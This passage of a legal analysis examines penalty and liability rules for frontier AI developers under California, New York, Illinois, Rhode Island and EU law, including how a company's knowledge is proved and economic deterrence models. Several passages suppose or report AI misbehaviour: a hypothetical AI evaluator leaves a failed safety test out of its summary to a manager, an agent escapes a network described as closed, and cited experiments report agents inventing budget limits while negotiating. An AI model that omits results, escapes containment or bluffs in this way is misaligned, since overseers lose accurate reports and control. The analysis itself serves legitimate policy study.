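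Illinois added a penalty for failing to hire an independent auditor. From 2028, large developers must have their compliance audited every year, and the auditor must describe any material departures from the requirements and the reasons for them. The developer must send a redacted copy of the report to the Attorney General. An audit could reveal a violation that the company had missed, and if the company repeated it after reading the report, it would struggle to claim that it did so unknowingly.

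A separate clause covers a basic disclosure statement, in which large developers give their addresses, owners and contact details. A developer that submits false information can owe $1,000 for each day that it fails to correct it. The penalty is low, but liability is strict, with no exception for honest errors. The lowest tier of California's July draft, by contrast, depended on what the company knew. Honest mistakes in more important documents, such as the framework, remain subject to the $1 million maximum.

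The New York and Illinois duties apply in addition to duties under other laws. Once the framework duties in California, New York and Illinois are all in force, a developer that skips a promised test could face a penalty of up to $1 million in each state for the same release. Only the states' attorneys general can seek these penalties. Wilson Sonsini notes that the New York and Illinois acts expressly deny private citizens a right to sue over violations, while California's act has no such provision.

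### Rhode Island and the model's state of mind

Rhode Island's S0358 would have given injured people a right to damages instead of creating a penalty payable to the state. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Sen. Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI* (2025) presents the bill and its House companion, H5224, as a single proposal. Senator Victoria Gu, the bill's sponsor, said it was narrowly about accidental harm, where an AI system does something harmful that its user never intended.

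The House bill, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025), made developers "strictly liable" for certain injuries, however much care they had taken. It covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million, as well as versions derived from them. The victim had to be someone other than the user, and had to show that the model caused the injury by behaving in a way that would count as negligence, an intentional wrong or a crime if a human adult had done it. The victim also had to show that neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended or reasonably anticipated that behaviour.

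Many crimes and civil wrongs require a particular state of mind, so a court would have had to decide how to apply that requirement to a computer program. Suppose an AI agent is asked to free up space on an office network, and it breaks into a neighbouring company's computers and destroys its files. Under the bill, the court would have presumed that the agent acted intentionally if a person who did the same would have. The developer could have offered evidence against the presumption, but could not have argued that AI systems are incapable of having mental states.

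Under the bill, liability would therefore have depended on the model's supposed state of mind but not on the developer's. A developer that had tested the agent for a year would have been as liable as one that hadn't tested it at all.

A developer had two defences. It could show that the model had met the standard of care expected of a human doing the same job, or that the model had merely performed worse than the user expected, in a way that would not have been wrongful in a human. Both defences concerned the model's conduct, so the developer's liability was strict but applied only when the model itself had done something that resembled a human fault.

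Although strict, this rule would not have covered the skipped test, because nobody was injured and the bill imposed no liability for risk alone. The rule would probably not have applied even if a terrorist had used the model to make a weapon, because the terrorist would have intended the model to help. The bill did not cap damages, so for an accident it covered, the amount would have depended on the injury.

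On 18 March 2025, a Senate committee recommended holding the bill for further study, and BillTrack50's *RI S0358* (2025) lists it as dead from 20 June. Representative Lauren Carson and three colleagues introduced a revised version in February 2026. That version, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026), extended the rule to users as well as bystanders and removed the computing threshold from the definition of a developer.

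The revised bill also made the defences "absolute" and applied them to claims under existing law. At present, a victim can sue a developer for negligence in designing or testing a model. The revised bill would have defeated that claim if the model had behaved as well as a competent human would have, even if the developer had knowingly designed or tested it carelessly.

### An Illinois bill to shield developers

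State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced Illinois Senate Bill 3444 on 4 February 2026. OpenAI supported it, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*. The bill would have protected developers from liability for "critical harms". The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* defines these as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, through a weapon of mass destruction or certain autonomous conduct by a model.

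A developer would have had this protection if it had not caused the harm "intentionally or recklessly" and had met some conditions. It had to publish a safety plan, follow the plan before releasing the model, and publish a transparency report at release. It could instead adopt the EU's safety and security requirements or make an agreement letting a federal agency study its models, provided it had produced a similar safety plan.

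A company that met the conditions would not have been liable for negligence alone. It could have published a poor plan, carefully followed it, and overlooked a danger that most of its competitors would have noticed. As long as it was not reckless, the victims of a resulting catastrophe could not have recovered damages from it. The shield would have applied only if at least 100 people were injured, so the same developer could have owed damages if its model had injured 20 people but not if it had injured 100.

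Under these conditions, a developer that failed to follow its plan could lose the shield even if it didn't know about the failure. Suppose the update in the skipped-test case had helped someone kill 200 people. The company hadn't followed its plan, so making an honest mistake would not by itself have preserved the shield. However, the bill waived the publication and compliance conditions if the developer did not "reasonably foresee" a material difference between the new model and one it had already evaluated in a similar way. The company would have argued that it reasonably expected the update to be no more dangerous than the original. The shield would then have depended on whether that expectation was reasonable, which is similar to asking whether the company was negligent.

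If the company had lost the shield, the victims would still have had to prove a claim under ordinary law. The bill contained no penalty for skipping a test when nobody was hurt. The shield covered developers' liability for harms, so it probably would not have stopped the state from collecting a civil penalty under another law for failing to follow a plan.

The bill missed its committee deadline. On 22 May 2026, the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). Pritzker signed SB 315 about six weeks later.

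### Comparison of the texts

The table shows what each law or bill requires before a developer has to pay. The first five rows concern fines or civil penalties, and the last two concern liability for actual harm.

| Law or bill | Fault required | Effect of fault on the amount | Is risk without harm enough? | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Intent or negligence | No express factor, but may affect gravity | Yes; a breach is enough | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |
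| EU AI Act, Article 99 | None stated; the Court might require intent or negligence | Express factor | Yes; a breach is enough | Up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, depending on the breach |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed | Knowledge for false statements; an unreasonable risk for the ban on dangerous releases | No separate maximum for knowing violations | Yes | $10 million, then $30 million |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | None stated, but honest and reasonable statements are exempt | Possible, as part of "severity" | Yes; a breach is enough | $1 million, then $3 million |
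| Illinois SB 315 | None stated, but honest and reasonable statements are exempt | Possible, as part of "severity" | Yes; a breach is enough | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Rhode Island S0358 and H5224 (2025) | None by the developer; the model's conduct must be wrongful by human standards | None | No; someone must suffer an injury | No limit on damages |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Intent or recklessness, if the developer meets the conditions for the shield | None | No; the bill concerns only critical harms | No penalty or limit on damages |

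## How a company's knowledge is proved

California's July draft set a higher penalty cap for knowing violations, and New York's original RAISE Act banned false statements only if a developer made them knowingly. Under rules like these, the state has to establish what the company had to know for its violation to count as knowing, and then show that the company knew it. Courts developed most of the relevant law in cases from other fields, involving acid shipments, insurance notices and deep fryers.

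### Knowing the facts and knowing the law

In the skipped-test case, the team knew that nobody had run the test but didn't know that the plan required it. That was a knowing violation if the law requires knowledge only of the facts, but not if the team also had to know the rule.

Section 7 of California's Penal Code defines "knowingly" as knowledge of the facts that bring an act within the code, and adds that a person need not know the act is unlawful. The court quoted this definition in *People v. Daniels*, a case about possession of a machine gun. The prosecution had to show that the defendant knew the weapon was a machine gun, but not that the defendant knew it was illegal to have one. In *People v. Calban*, a court gave "knowing" the same meaning in an election case.

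The defendant's knowledge of the facts need not be exact. In *People v. King* (2006), which concerned a rifle cut down to less than 26 inches, the California Supreme Court held that the prosecution had to prove the owner knew the rifle was short, but not that the owner knew its exact dimensions. By analogy, an evaluator who saw a model give dangerous help with a pathogen would know the relevant fact, even without knowing how far the model had exceeded the plan's threshold.

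These cases concern crimes, so a court applying a civil penalty could borrow their definition but would not have to. The term "knowing violation" is also harder to interpret than knowing possession of a machine gun, because it could mean either knowingly doing the forbidden thing or knowing that it is forbidden.

The U.S. Supreme Court considered a similar phrase in *United States v. International Minerals & Chemical Corp* (1971). A federal statute punished anyone who "knowingly violates" safety regulations on dangerous cargo. Prosecutors accused a company of shipping sulphuric acid and another acid without writing "Corrosive Liquid" on the shipping papers. The trial judge dismissed the charge because it did not allege a knowing violation of the regulation.

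The Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three. The majority read "regulations" as shorthand for the specific acts that the regulations prohibit, so prosecutors had to prove only that the company knew what it was shipping. Ignorance of the labelling rule was therefore no defence, although a shipper who honestly believed that the acid was distilled water would not be guilty. The majority added that anyone who handles such dangerous goods should expect regulation, and that the law can presume they know about it. It suggested that this presumption might not hold for everyday goods such as pencils or dental floss.

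Justice Potter Stewart, dissenting, thought the majority had effectively deleted the word "knowingly". He quoted an earlier judge's comparison with a law against knowingly selling adulterated milk. A seller breaks that law by selling milk he knows is adulterated, even if he has never heard of the law. But if a statute punishes people who knowingly violate a regulation, it seems natural to require that they know what the regulation says. Stewart also pointed out that regulators had asked Congress in 1960 to remove or replace "knowingly" because it made prosecutions difficult, and that Congress had kept it.

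On the majority's view, the team that skipped the test committed a knowing violation if the plan's requirement counts as law rather than as another fact. On Stewart's view, the violation was unknowing. A California court would have had some reason to side with Stewart on the July draft. The drafters treated late publication as a typical unknowing violation, even though staff who miss a publication deadline usually know that they haven't published the report.

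The two views differ less for large companies. Stewart conceded that juries would easily infer that regular shippers knew the rules, and worried mainly about a person who might ship one dangerous package in a lifetime. A company that trains frontier models would struggle to convince anyone that it had never heard of the laws on them, but it could more plausibly claim to have misunderstood those laws.

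### Mistaken readings of a duty

Two Supreme Court decisions deal with companies that knew a law existed but may have misread it. The first, *Safeco Insurance Co. of America v. Burr* (2007), concerned the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires insurers to notify customers whom they charge more because of a credit report. Safeco believed this duty did not apply to the first price it offered a new customer. The Court held that it could, so Safeco had misread the act.

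The plaintiffs relied on a provision that imposes liability only on a company that "willfully fails to comply". The insurers argued that this covered only knowing violations, but the Court held that it covered reckless ones too. According to the Federal Bar Association (2007), the Court considered a company reckless only if its reading of the law carried a risk of violation "substantially greater" than that of a merely careless reading. Safeco still won because its reading was "not objectively unreasonable", in the Court's words as quoted by the law firm Simpson Thacher, given the unclear text and the lack of guidance.

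The second decision, *United States ex rel. Schutte v. Supervalu Inc* (2023), concerned pharmacies' claims for payment from Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes. The False Claims Act penalises those who "knowingly" submit false claims, and the dispute was over the ambiguous phrase "usual and customary". A lower court had held that a company could not act knowingly if its conduct fitted an objectively reasonable reading of an unclear rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Addresses Scope of False Claims Act's Knowledge Requirement* (2023) explains that the Supreme Court unanimously rejected this approach. The Court held that knowledge depended on what the pharmacies actually believed about their claims.

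The two tests can lead to opposite results. In the earlier example, a plan commits a company to testing every "new model". One company's managers believe that this includes updates, but they use a lawyer's respectable argument that it doesn't as cover for skipping the test. *Safeco* would probably protect them because the reading is reasonable, but *SuperValu* would not, because they didn't believe it. If another company sincerely adopts a reading that no careful lawyer would accept, it may have been reckless under *Safeco*, but it has a good defence under *SuperValu* if it never suspected that it was wrong.

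Which test applies depends partly on the statute's wording. *Safeco* interpreted "willfully", which is close to the "willful or reckless" in California's draft of 8 July. *SuperValu* interpreted "knowingly", which is closer to the wording that replaced it eight days later. The comparison is imperfect because the False Claims Act defines "knowingly" to include deliberate ignorance and recklessness, while the later draft had no such definition. State courts also don't have to follow federal decisions about federal statutes when they interpret state laws.

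A mistake about the law was no excuse for the acid shipper in the 1971 decision but could be one for a pharmacy in *SuperValu*, because each violation required knowledge of a different fact. A shipper can know that a drum contains acid without knowing any law, but a pharmacy that misunderstands "usual and customary" may not know that its claim is false. By the same reasoning, the team that misread the plan may have knowingly skipped a required test, but it would not have made a knowingly false statement by telling the public that the company had followed its plan.

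### Finding the knowledge inside a company

A company can know things only through the people who work for it, so the law needs a rule for whose knowledge counts. The basic rule in American criminal law comes from a 1909 railway case. According to *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, a *University of Chicago Law Review* essay, the Supreme Court held that courts could attribute to a corporation the knowledge and purposes of agents acting within their authority. One employee's knowledge can therefore be enough, even if the executives know nothing.

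The essay points out that this rule leaves a gap. Managers could protect a company by dividing the work so that no employee knew enough to recognise a crime. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court approved a controversial way to close the gap.

Banks had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government within 15 days. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a bank customer named James McDonough handed a teller several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000, and received a single cash payment of more than $10,000. The bank filed no reports until it received a grand jury subpoena in 1985. A jury convicted the bank of 31 offences but acquitted McDonough and two head tellers.

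The trial judge had told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew in the course of their jobs. If one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement and two others knew the rest, the bank knew the whole requirement. The bank objected that this allowed the jury to convict it merely for having poor internal communications. The First Circuit upheld the instruction. It reasoned that large companies divide up knowledge as they divide up work, and can't plead innocence on the ground that no single employee knew everything.

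That reasoning prevents a company from benefiting by deliberately keeping information divided among its employees, but it also covers companies where the division is accidental. Suppose one employee knows that a model failed a safety test and another knows that it will be released on Friday. Neither knows that the company is about to release an unsafe model. Saying that the company knows means that it should have connected the two facts, which would ordinarily be a finding of negligence. A legislature that sets a higher penalty for knowing violations presumably wants to distinguish them from negligent ones.

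The case also supports combining employees' knowledge less strongly than the jury instruction suggests. Besides knowledge, prosecutors had to prove wilfulness, either through an employee who deliberately failed to file a report or through "flagrant organizational indifference" to the law. A teller testified that she and a head teller both knew the withdrawals were reportable, and that the head teller once chose not to file a report because McDonough was "a good customer". The jury could therefore have found that the bank knew without combining what different employees knew.

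Later courts have not consistently embraced the idea of collective knowledge. Covington's *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (2026) says it appears only "sporadically" in the case law. In December 2025, Todd Blanche, a senior Justice Department official, told federal prosecutors to seek criminal resolutions against companies only when they could identify culpable individuals, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). Robins Kaplan, another firm, says new guidance steers prosecutors away from "abstract theories of collective knowledge".

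That policy does not bind a state attorney general who wants a civil penalty, but a company would no doubt cite it. European regulators can largely avoid the problem if *Deutsche Wohnen* applies, because they would not have to identify a culpable employee.

### Substitutes for actual knowledge

If nobody actually knew, the state may be able to rely on a substitute for actual knowledge. The broader substitute is constructive knowledge, which the law attributes to someone who would have learned a fact by making reasonable inquiries. A manager who ignores a warning in their inbox has constructive knowledge of it. This is very close to negligence. A law that says only "knowing" would ordinarily exclude constructive knowledge, so a legislature that wants to include it can write "knew or should have known". New York's amended reporting duty falls between actual and constructive knowledge, because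 it requires actual knowledge of the facts but not of what they imply.

Wilful blindness is narrower. The leading case, *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), concerned a deep fryer whose outside stays cool. According to Foley & Lardner's *Supreme Court Says Willful Blindness Can Satisfy Knowledge Requirement For Induced Infringment*, a Hong Kong manufacturer bought a fryer made by the French company SEB, copied everything but its cosmetic features, and supplied the copies to an American competitor. The manufacturer hired a patent lawyer to check whether it could legally use the design, but did not tell the lawyer it had copied SEB's product.

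SEB had to show that the manufacturer knew that the sales it encouraged infringed a patent. The lower court had accepted "deliberate indifference to a known risk" in place of knowledge. *A Summary of the Supreme Court's Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A* (Arner, 2011) explains that the Supreme Court rejected that standard but accepted wilful blindness. The defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it, as the manufacturer did by withholding information from the lawyer.

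Under this standard, a developer is wilfully blind if its managers expect a model to fail a biological weapons test and cancel the test for that reason. A developer that never thought about biological weapons is not wilfully blind, however careless it was. A developer that saw a small chance of failure and released the model anyway is not wilfully blind either, although it may be reckless.

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, argue for a fairly broad use of the willful blindness doctrine. They suggest that courts may infer that a company was aware of the danger if it deliberately declines to use available tests to investigate how an opaque AI system behaves under stress. The inference is strong when a company abandons a test after seeing worrying early results, but weaker when it skips a test to save money, because that doesn't show that anyone believed the model was probably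 dangerous. A rule that penalized only knowing violations would not reach the second company, and might reward it for not testing.

A legal duty to investigate can make the substitute unnecessary. In the acid case, the Supreme Court discussed an earlier prosecution of a trucking company under a rule that required drivers carrying explosives to avoid tunnels and crowded streets where practicable. Prosecutors could prove a knowing violation by showing that the company knew of a safer route, or that it "willfully neglected" its duty to look for one. A company that promises a test in its safety plan arguably takes on a similar duty. Managers who know about the promise and skip the test have knowingly broken the plan, even if they have no idea what the test would have found.

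### A warning nobody read

These doctrines can give different results on the same facts. Suppose a developer's plan requires extra safeguards before the release of any model that scores above a certain level on a biological weapons test. An evaluator runs the test and logs a warning that the score is too high. The evaluator works on several models and doesn't know when this one will be released. The manager who approves releases never opens the log and approves the model, which the company releases without the safeguards. A compliance officer who knows the plan well sees the manager's approval and certifies in a public report that the release followed the plan.

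| Doctrine | Was the release a knowing violation? |
|---|---|
| One person's actual knowledge | No. Nobody knew both that the model had failed and that the company was releasing it without safeguards |
| One employee's knowledge, attributed to the company | No. The company knew the test result through the evaluator, but no employee knew of the breach |
| Combined knowledge | Yes. The evaluator knew the result, the manager knew of the release, and the officer knew the rule |
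| Constructive knowledge | Yes, if the law accepts it, since a reasonable company would have read its own safety warnings |
| Wilful blindness | No. The manager failed to look but did not avoid the log on purpose |

Small changes to the facts can reverse these answers. If the evaluator knew the plan, later saw the release announced without safeguards and kept quiet, one employee would have known all the facts of a continuing breach. If the manager avoided reading the log after hearing rumours of a terrible score, the manager may have been wilfully blind. If the company had ignored dozens of earlier warnings, the state could argue flagrant indifference.

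Under California's July draft, a junior evaluator's silence could therefore have raised the maximum penalty for this release tenfold, even though the executives would have been no more to blame. The enacted law avoids this problem for the release itself because its maximum does not depend on what the company knew.

The officer honestly believed the certificate was true, so New York's original ban on knowingly false statements would have covered it only if a court combined what the officer said with what the evaluator knew. Under California's enacted law, that belief alone would not protect the company, and a court might well find it unreasonable to certify a release without checking the test results.

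### Four kinds of unknowing violation

Leaving a warning unread is only one way to break a law without knowing it. Unknowing violations by AI developers fall into roughly four kinds, and the doctrines affect each differently.

| Kind | Example | What could make it count as knowing | What could make it blameless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread duty | A team thinks that "new model" excludes updates | A rule that requires knowledge of the facts only, or proof that the team doubted its own reading | Unclear wording and careful advice |
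| Missed fact | A supplier's software returns the results of an older model | An employee who noticed the error, or a manager who avoided finding out | An error that no reasonable check would have caught |
| Failed procedure | The release software publishes a model before the last test finishes | Repeated failures that managers chose to ignore | A first failure in a system that the company had tested properly |
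| Unforeseen model behaviour | An AI agent escapes a network that the plan described as closed | Staff who had already seen the agent do it | Behaviour that no reasonable test would have revealed |

A misread duty is the easiest kind of violation to reclassify as knowing, because everyone involved usually knows the facts. Under the Supreme Court's approach in the acid shipment case, most such violations would be knowing. The other three kinds involve facts that the staff involved did not know, so the state has to show that someone else at the company knew them or that the company avoided finding out. The kinds can overlap. The unread warning was a missed fact for the compliance officer, but it was also a failed procedure if the company had no system for passing on warnings.

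Companies are likely to find it harder over time to plead that an AI system's behaviour was unforeseen. Gervais and Nay argue that evidence of AI systems pursuing goals in unexpected ways makes it harder for developers and deployers to deny that they were aware of the risk. Their approach would increasingly treat releases into high-risk fields as possibly reckless, and reserve negligence for dangers that nobody has yet documented. The argument is reasonable for recklessness, but knowledge requires more. A developer may know that AI agents sometimes escape restrictions without knowing that a particular agent will escape a particular network. Once staff have watched that happen, they know much more about the risk, and the company will find it difficult to describe a second escape as unforeseen.

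### What an AI system "knew"

Suppose the evaluator in the earlier example was an AI agent. It ran the test, wrote in its working notes that the score was too high, and left the result out of the summary it sent to the manager. No human read the notes. If a human evaluator had done this, a court could have attributed that person's knowledge to the company. It is unclear whether an AI agent has any knowledge to attribute.

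This problem would grow if companies used AI agents for more of their compliance work. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) describes companies' efforts to build agents that can do computer-based tasks as well as human experts. Such agents could replace the manager and the compliance officer too, and then there might be no human whose knowledge the state could prove.

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that today's AI programs don't have intentions in the way that humans do, so laws that depend on intention could give immunity to people who use AI. To avoid this, they propose judging the people and companies behind a program by objective standards. Where a human would be liable only for acting purposely, knowingly or recklessly, those who design, maintain and implement an AI program would have to take reasonable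 care. Otherwise, a company could reduce its legal duties by replacing an employee with software.

Ayres and Balkin use defamation as an example. American public figures who sue for defamation must show that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A language model that generates a false accusation of a crime has neither state of mind, so a public figure could never win under that test. Ayres and Balkin would treat the model as a product that may be defectively designed, and ask whether its designers chose training data carefully, tested the model and filtered harmful output. They would keep the ordinary rules for a human who publishes what the model wrote, because humans have intentions.

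Ayres and Balkin also explain why the law sometimes protects careless people by requiring proof of what they actually thought. The main reason is that people who fear being held liable for an honest mistake may avoid valuable activities, such as political speech. Ayres and Balkin argue that this reason does not apply to an AI program, which has no liberty to protect and does not fear lawsuits. But the developer pays the damages, and the risk of liability can deter a developer from releasing something useful. Ayres and Balkin's best answer is that a reasonableness standard is flexible and requires developers to reduce risks, not eliminate them.

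Under this approach, the state would not need to show that the AI evaluator knew about the failed test. It would ask whether the developer took reasonable care in training and supervising the agent, such as by comparing the agent's summaries with the raw results. But this is a proposal to change the law. A court could not easily treat a careless violation as a knowing one if the legislature had set different penalties for the two.

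A legislature could remove the state-of-mind requirement. Ayres and Balkin mention a 2023 Senate bill on AI in finance that would have done so for securities violations and imposed strict liability on anyone who had not taken reasonable steps to prevent them. They also suggest that courts should, where necessary, presume that AI programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions. A court that did so might treat the missing result as a deliberate omission, but it would still have to decide whether that made the company's violation knowing.

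Gervais and Nay argue that legal intent has never depended on what happens inside a mind. Courts enforce a contract that one party secretly meant as a joke, and they convict corporations, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay therefore criticise the view that AI systems can't have intentions because they lack mental states. They call this view "metaphysical denial" and cite Ayres and Balkin as an example. They would instead ask whether treating an AI system's conduct as intentional serves the purpose of a particular law, and would attribute that conduct to the humans or companies behind the system.

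Gervais and Nay support this with two experiments. In 50 trials, an AI agent had to build a working piece of server software while the researchers introduced faults such as missing components and corrupted settings. The agent changed its methods but never switched goals, even when it gave up. In 100 simulated negotiations over a software licence, pairs of agents bluffed in ways their instructions hadn't mentioned, for example by inventing limits on their budgets. Gervais and Nay point out that courts infer purpose from similar behaviour in humans.

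The experiments are better evidence of purpose than of knowledge. An agent that keeps trying to finish a task behaves as if it has a goal, but a knowing violation requires awareness of a particular fact, such as a failed test. The criticism also overstates the disagreement between the two sides, since Ayres and Balkin are willing to ascribe intentions to AI programs. Gervais and Nay would not transfer a machine's guilty mind to anyone in criminal law. They would instead consider whether the people who deployed the system were reckless, which again makes the company's own conduct decisive.

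A court could probably decide the case of the AI evaluator without settling whether software knows anything. An owner who ignores a smoke alarm can be at fault even though the alarm doesn't know that the building is on fire. The agent's notes were in the company's records, and the court could ask whether a reasonable developer would have read them. If so, the developer was careless, but it would owe no penalty under a law that penalises only knowing violations, unless someone had avoided the notes on purpose.

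## How the rule changes a developer's precautions

If a developer owes nothing for overlooking its own AI agent's notes, it has little financial reason to read them. A penalty for unknowing violations can affect decisions the company makes long before a mistake, such as how many people will check a release, who will read the warnings, and whether its software will block a model whose tests haven't finished. It can't deter people at the moment they make the mistake, because they don't know they are making one. Economists have worked out roughly how large the penalty has to be to affect the earlier decisions.

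### The basic formula

In *Crime and punishment*, Becker (1968) analysed law enforcement as a set of policy choices. The state decides the size and form of punishments and how much to spend on police and courts, which affects how many offenders it catches. Fleury (2019), in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*, explains that Becker counted both crime and the fight against it as costs to society. The best policy minimises the total, which means tolerating some offences because preventing them would cost more than the harm they do.

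*Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell, 2002) applies the same reasoning to accidents. In its example, an accident would cause a loss of 100, and a person can make it less likely by taking care.

| Level of care | Cost of care | Chance of an accident | Expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15% | 15 | 15 |
| Moderate | 3 | 10% | 10 | 13 |
| High | 6 | 8% | 8 | 14 |

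Moderate care is best for society. It costs 3 and reduces the expected loss by 5, whereas moving from moderate to high care costs another 3 and reduces the loss by only 2. A person who never pays for accidents will take no care. Under strict liability, the person pays for every accident, so the last column shows their own costs. Moderate care is then their cheapest choice, and no court has to work out what moderate care is.

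This works only if the person always pays. When the state catches some violators and misses others, it has to charge the ones it catches more. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, give the formula, which they trace back to Jeremy Bentham in 1789:

**penalty = harm ÷ probability of detection**

If a company does $1 million of harm and has a 50% chance of being caught, the penalty should be $2 million. The company then pays $1 million on average, which equals the harm it causes. If collecting the penalty costs the state money, Polinsky and Shavell add that cost to the penalty.

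The formula also works for breaches that only create a risk. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a firm that stores chemicals in a substandard tank, which has a 10% chance of rupturing and causing $10 million of harm. The state can fine the firm $10 million if the tank ruptures, or $1 million for using the tank at all. If the state always catches the firm, and the firm cares only about its average costs, both fines deter it equally. For an AI developer, the "harm" in the formula is how much the breach raised the chance of a catastrophe, multiplied by the damage the catastrophe would do.

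The formula does not include what the violator knew, but knowledge can still affect the penalty because a company that knows it is breaking the law can hide the evidence. If hiding it reduces the chance of detection from one in two to one in twenty, the formula makes the penalty ten times larger. California's July draft happened to use the same ratio for a first dangerous violation. On this reasoning, knowing violators pay more because they are harder to catch, not because they are more to blame, so a company that openly holds back a report for a day would pay no extra.

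### Strict liability, negligence and knowledge

In Shavell's example, a court applying a negligence rule could require moderate care. Anyone who met that standard would spend 3 on care and owe nothing, while anyone who took no care would expect to pay 15. Polinsky and Shavell show that strict liability and negligence can both lead to the best level of care.

Strict liability is usually easier for courts to apply than negligence, because a court needs to know only the harm, which it can measure after an accident. Under negligence, the court also has to decide how much care was worth taking and how much the company took.

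This advantage is smaller under AI safety laws, where most violations injure nobody. To set a strict penalty with the formula, a court would have to estimate whether skipping a test added one chance in ten thousand of a mass killing, or one in a million. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge that the expected harm from a dangerous act can be hard to calculate. A judge may find it easier to decide whether a careful company would have run the test.

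Strict liability can encourage precautions that a court would struggle to check. In an example from Shavell (2018), drivers who text may expect to escape liability under a negligence rule because texting is difficult to prove. Under strict liability, they pay for any harm they cause, so they have a reason to stop. Similarly, a court can establish whether a developer ran a biological weapons test, but it may never learn whether the evaluators tried hard to get dangerous answers out of the model.

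Strict liability also affects how often a developer does something risky. A developer that meets a negligence standard pays nothing for the danger that remains, so it may release more models than it would under strict liability. Polinsky and Shavell consider this a serious weakness of fault-based rules when the remaining danger is large.

Knowledge-based liability gives companies the least reason to take precautions. A company that tests a model and finds a danger has to fix it or become a knowing violator, while a company that doesn't test can release the model and owe nothing. Polinsky and Shavell mention a related problem that Jennifer Arlen studied in 1994: a corporation may prefer not to monitor its employees if discovering and reporting their violations would make it liable.

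*Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) summarises two 1992 articles, one by Shavell and one by Louis Kaplow and Shavell, on whether liability rules lead people to investigate the risks they create. Strict liability leads to the right amount of investigation, because a company that must pay for any harm it causes gains by finding the danger early. The effect of a negligence rule depends on details such as whether courts consider only how carefully a company acted or also whether it should have investigated. Kaplow and Shavell argue that negligence can encourage too much investigation, because people who meet the standard of care avoid liability altogether.

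Bajtelsmit and Thistle add that insurance can make ignorance more attractive. A company that doesn't know whether its product is dangerous can insure at a price that reflects the average risk. If it investigates, it may learn that its risk is well above average and it faces higher costs. Under both strict liability and negligence, a company that dislikes uncertainty may therefore prefer not to know. This would affect civil penalties only if insurers were allowed to cover them.

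### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A developer can check a new model for a dangerous defect before releasing it. The check costs $200,000 and always finds the defect if it is present, which it is 20% of the time. Repairing the defect costs $300,000. The state detects half of all violations, courts always impose the maximum penalty, and the developer chooses whatever is cheapest on average.

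Checking costs $200,000 and leads to a $300,000 repair 20% of the time, for an average cost of $260,000. A developer that doesn't check releases a defective model 20% of the time. The state catches half of these, so the developer pays the penalty for one unchecked release in ten.

| Rule | Average cost of not checking | Does the developer check? |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty only for a known defect | $0 | No |
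| Penalty of $100,000 for any defect | $10,000 | No |
| Penalty of $1 million for any defect | $100,000 | No |
| Penalty of $2.6 million for any defect | $260,000 | Both choices cost the same |
| Penalty of $520,000 for failing to check | $260,000 | Both choices cost the same |

The maximum penalty for such a release was $100,000 in the July draft and is $1 million in the enacted law. The higher cap makes an unknowing violation ten times as expensive, but the developer would still save $160,000 by not checking.

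More enforcement wouldn't solve this problem. Even if the state caught every defective release, a penalty capped at $1 million would cost the developer only $200,000 on average, less than the $260,000 average cost of checking and repairing. In Becker's framework, a state can make up for a low chance of detection with a high penalty, or the reverse, but this cap is too low for better detection to make up for it.

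The check prevents a defective release one time in five, so for society it is worth its $260,000 cost if each defective release does at least $1.3 million of expected harm. Dividing that $1.3 million by the 50% chance of detection gives $2.6 million, the same penalty at which the developer starts to check.

A dangerous model could easily exceed that threshold. If the defect adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster costing $50 billion, the expected harm is $5 million and the formula gives a penalty of $10 million. Each check would then be worth $1 million to society and cost $260,000, but a developer whose penalty was capped at $1 million would skip it.

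### Penalising the missing check

A much smaller penalty is enough if the violation is the failure to check. The developer would then pay for half of its unchecked releases instead of a tenth, so it would start checking once the penalty passed $520,000, well within California's $1 million maximum. SB 53 works this way for any check that a developer has promised in its framework.

A missing check is probably also easier to detect than a hidden defect. Polinsky and Shavell note that checking whether an oil shipper maintains its tanks properly may be easier than catching a ship leaking oil at sea. Similarly, an auditor can ask for the records of a test. If the state caught 80% of missing checks, a penalty of $325,000 would be enough.

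However, the example assumes that courts impose the maximum. A judge would have to impose $520,000, more than half of California's maximum, on a company that had hurt nobody and that, four times out of five, had released a safe model. A judge who measured "severity" mainly by consequences might impose far less.

The developer can also avoid the penalty by not promising the check. Keeping the promise costs $260,000 on average, and leaving it out of the framework may cost nothing, so a tougher penalty for broken promises could lead companies to make fewer promises. This may be the penalty's most serious weakness in California. Legislators can limit the problem by requiring particular checks or, as New York does, by demanding detail.

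Under a penalty for failing to check, a developer that knows about the promise only has to compare the cost of checking with the penalty. A company whose staff misread the promise doesn't make that comparison, because they think no check is due. The penalty can still change how much the company spends on making sure its staff understand the plan. Polinsky and Shavell argue that an employer that has to pay will train and monitor its employees accordingly.

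Suppose staff misread the plan in 2% of releases and so skip a required check. A second reader would cost $2,000 per release and catch every misreading.

- Without the second reader, a $1 million penalty costs the company $10,000 per release on average.
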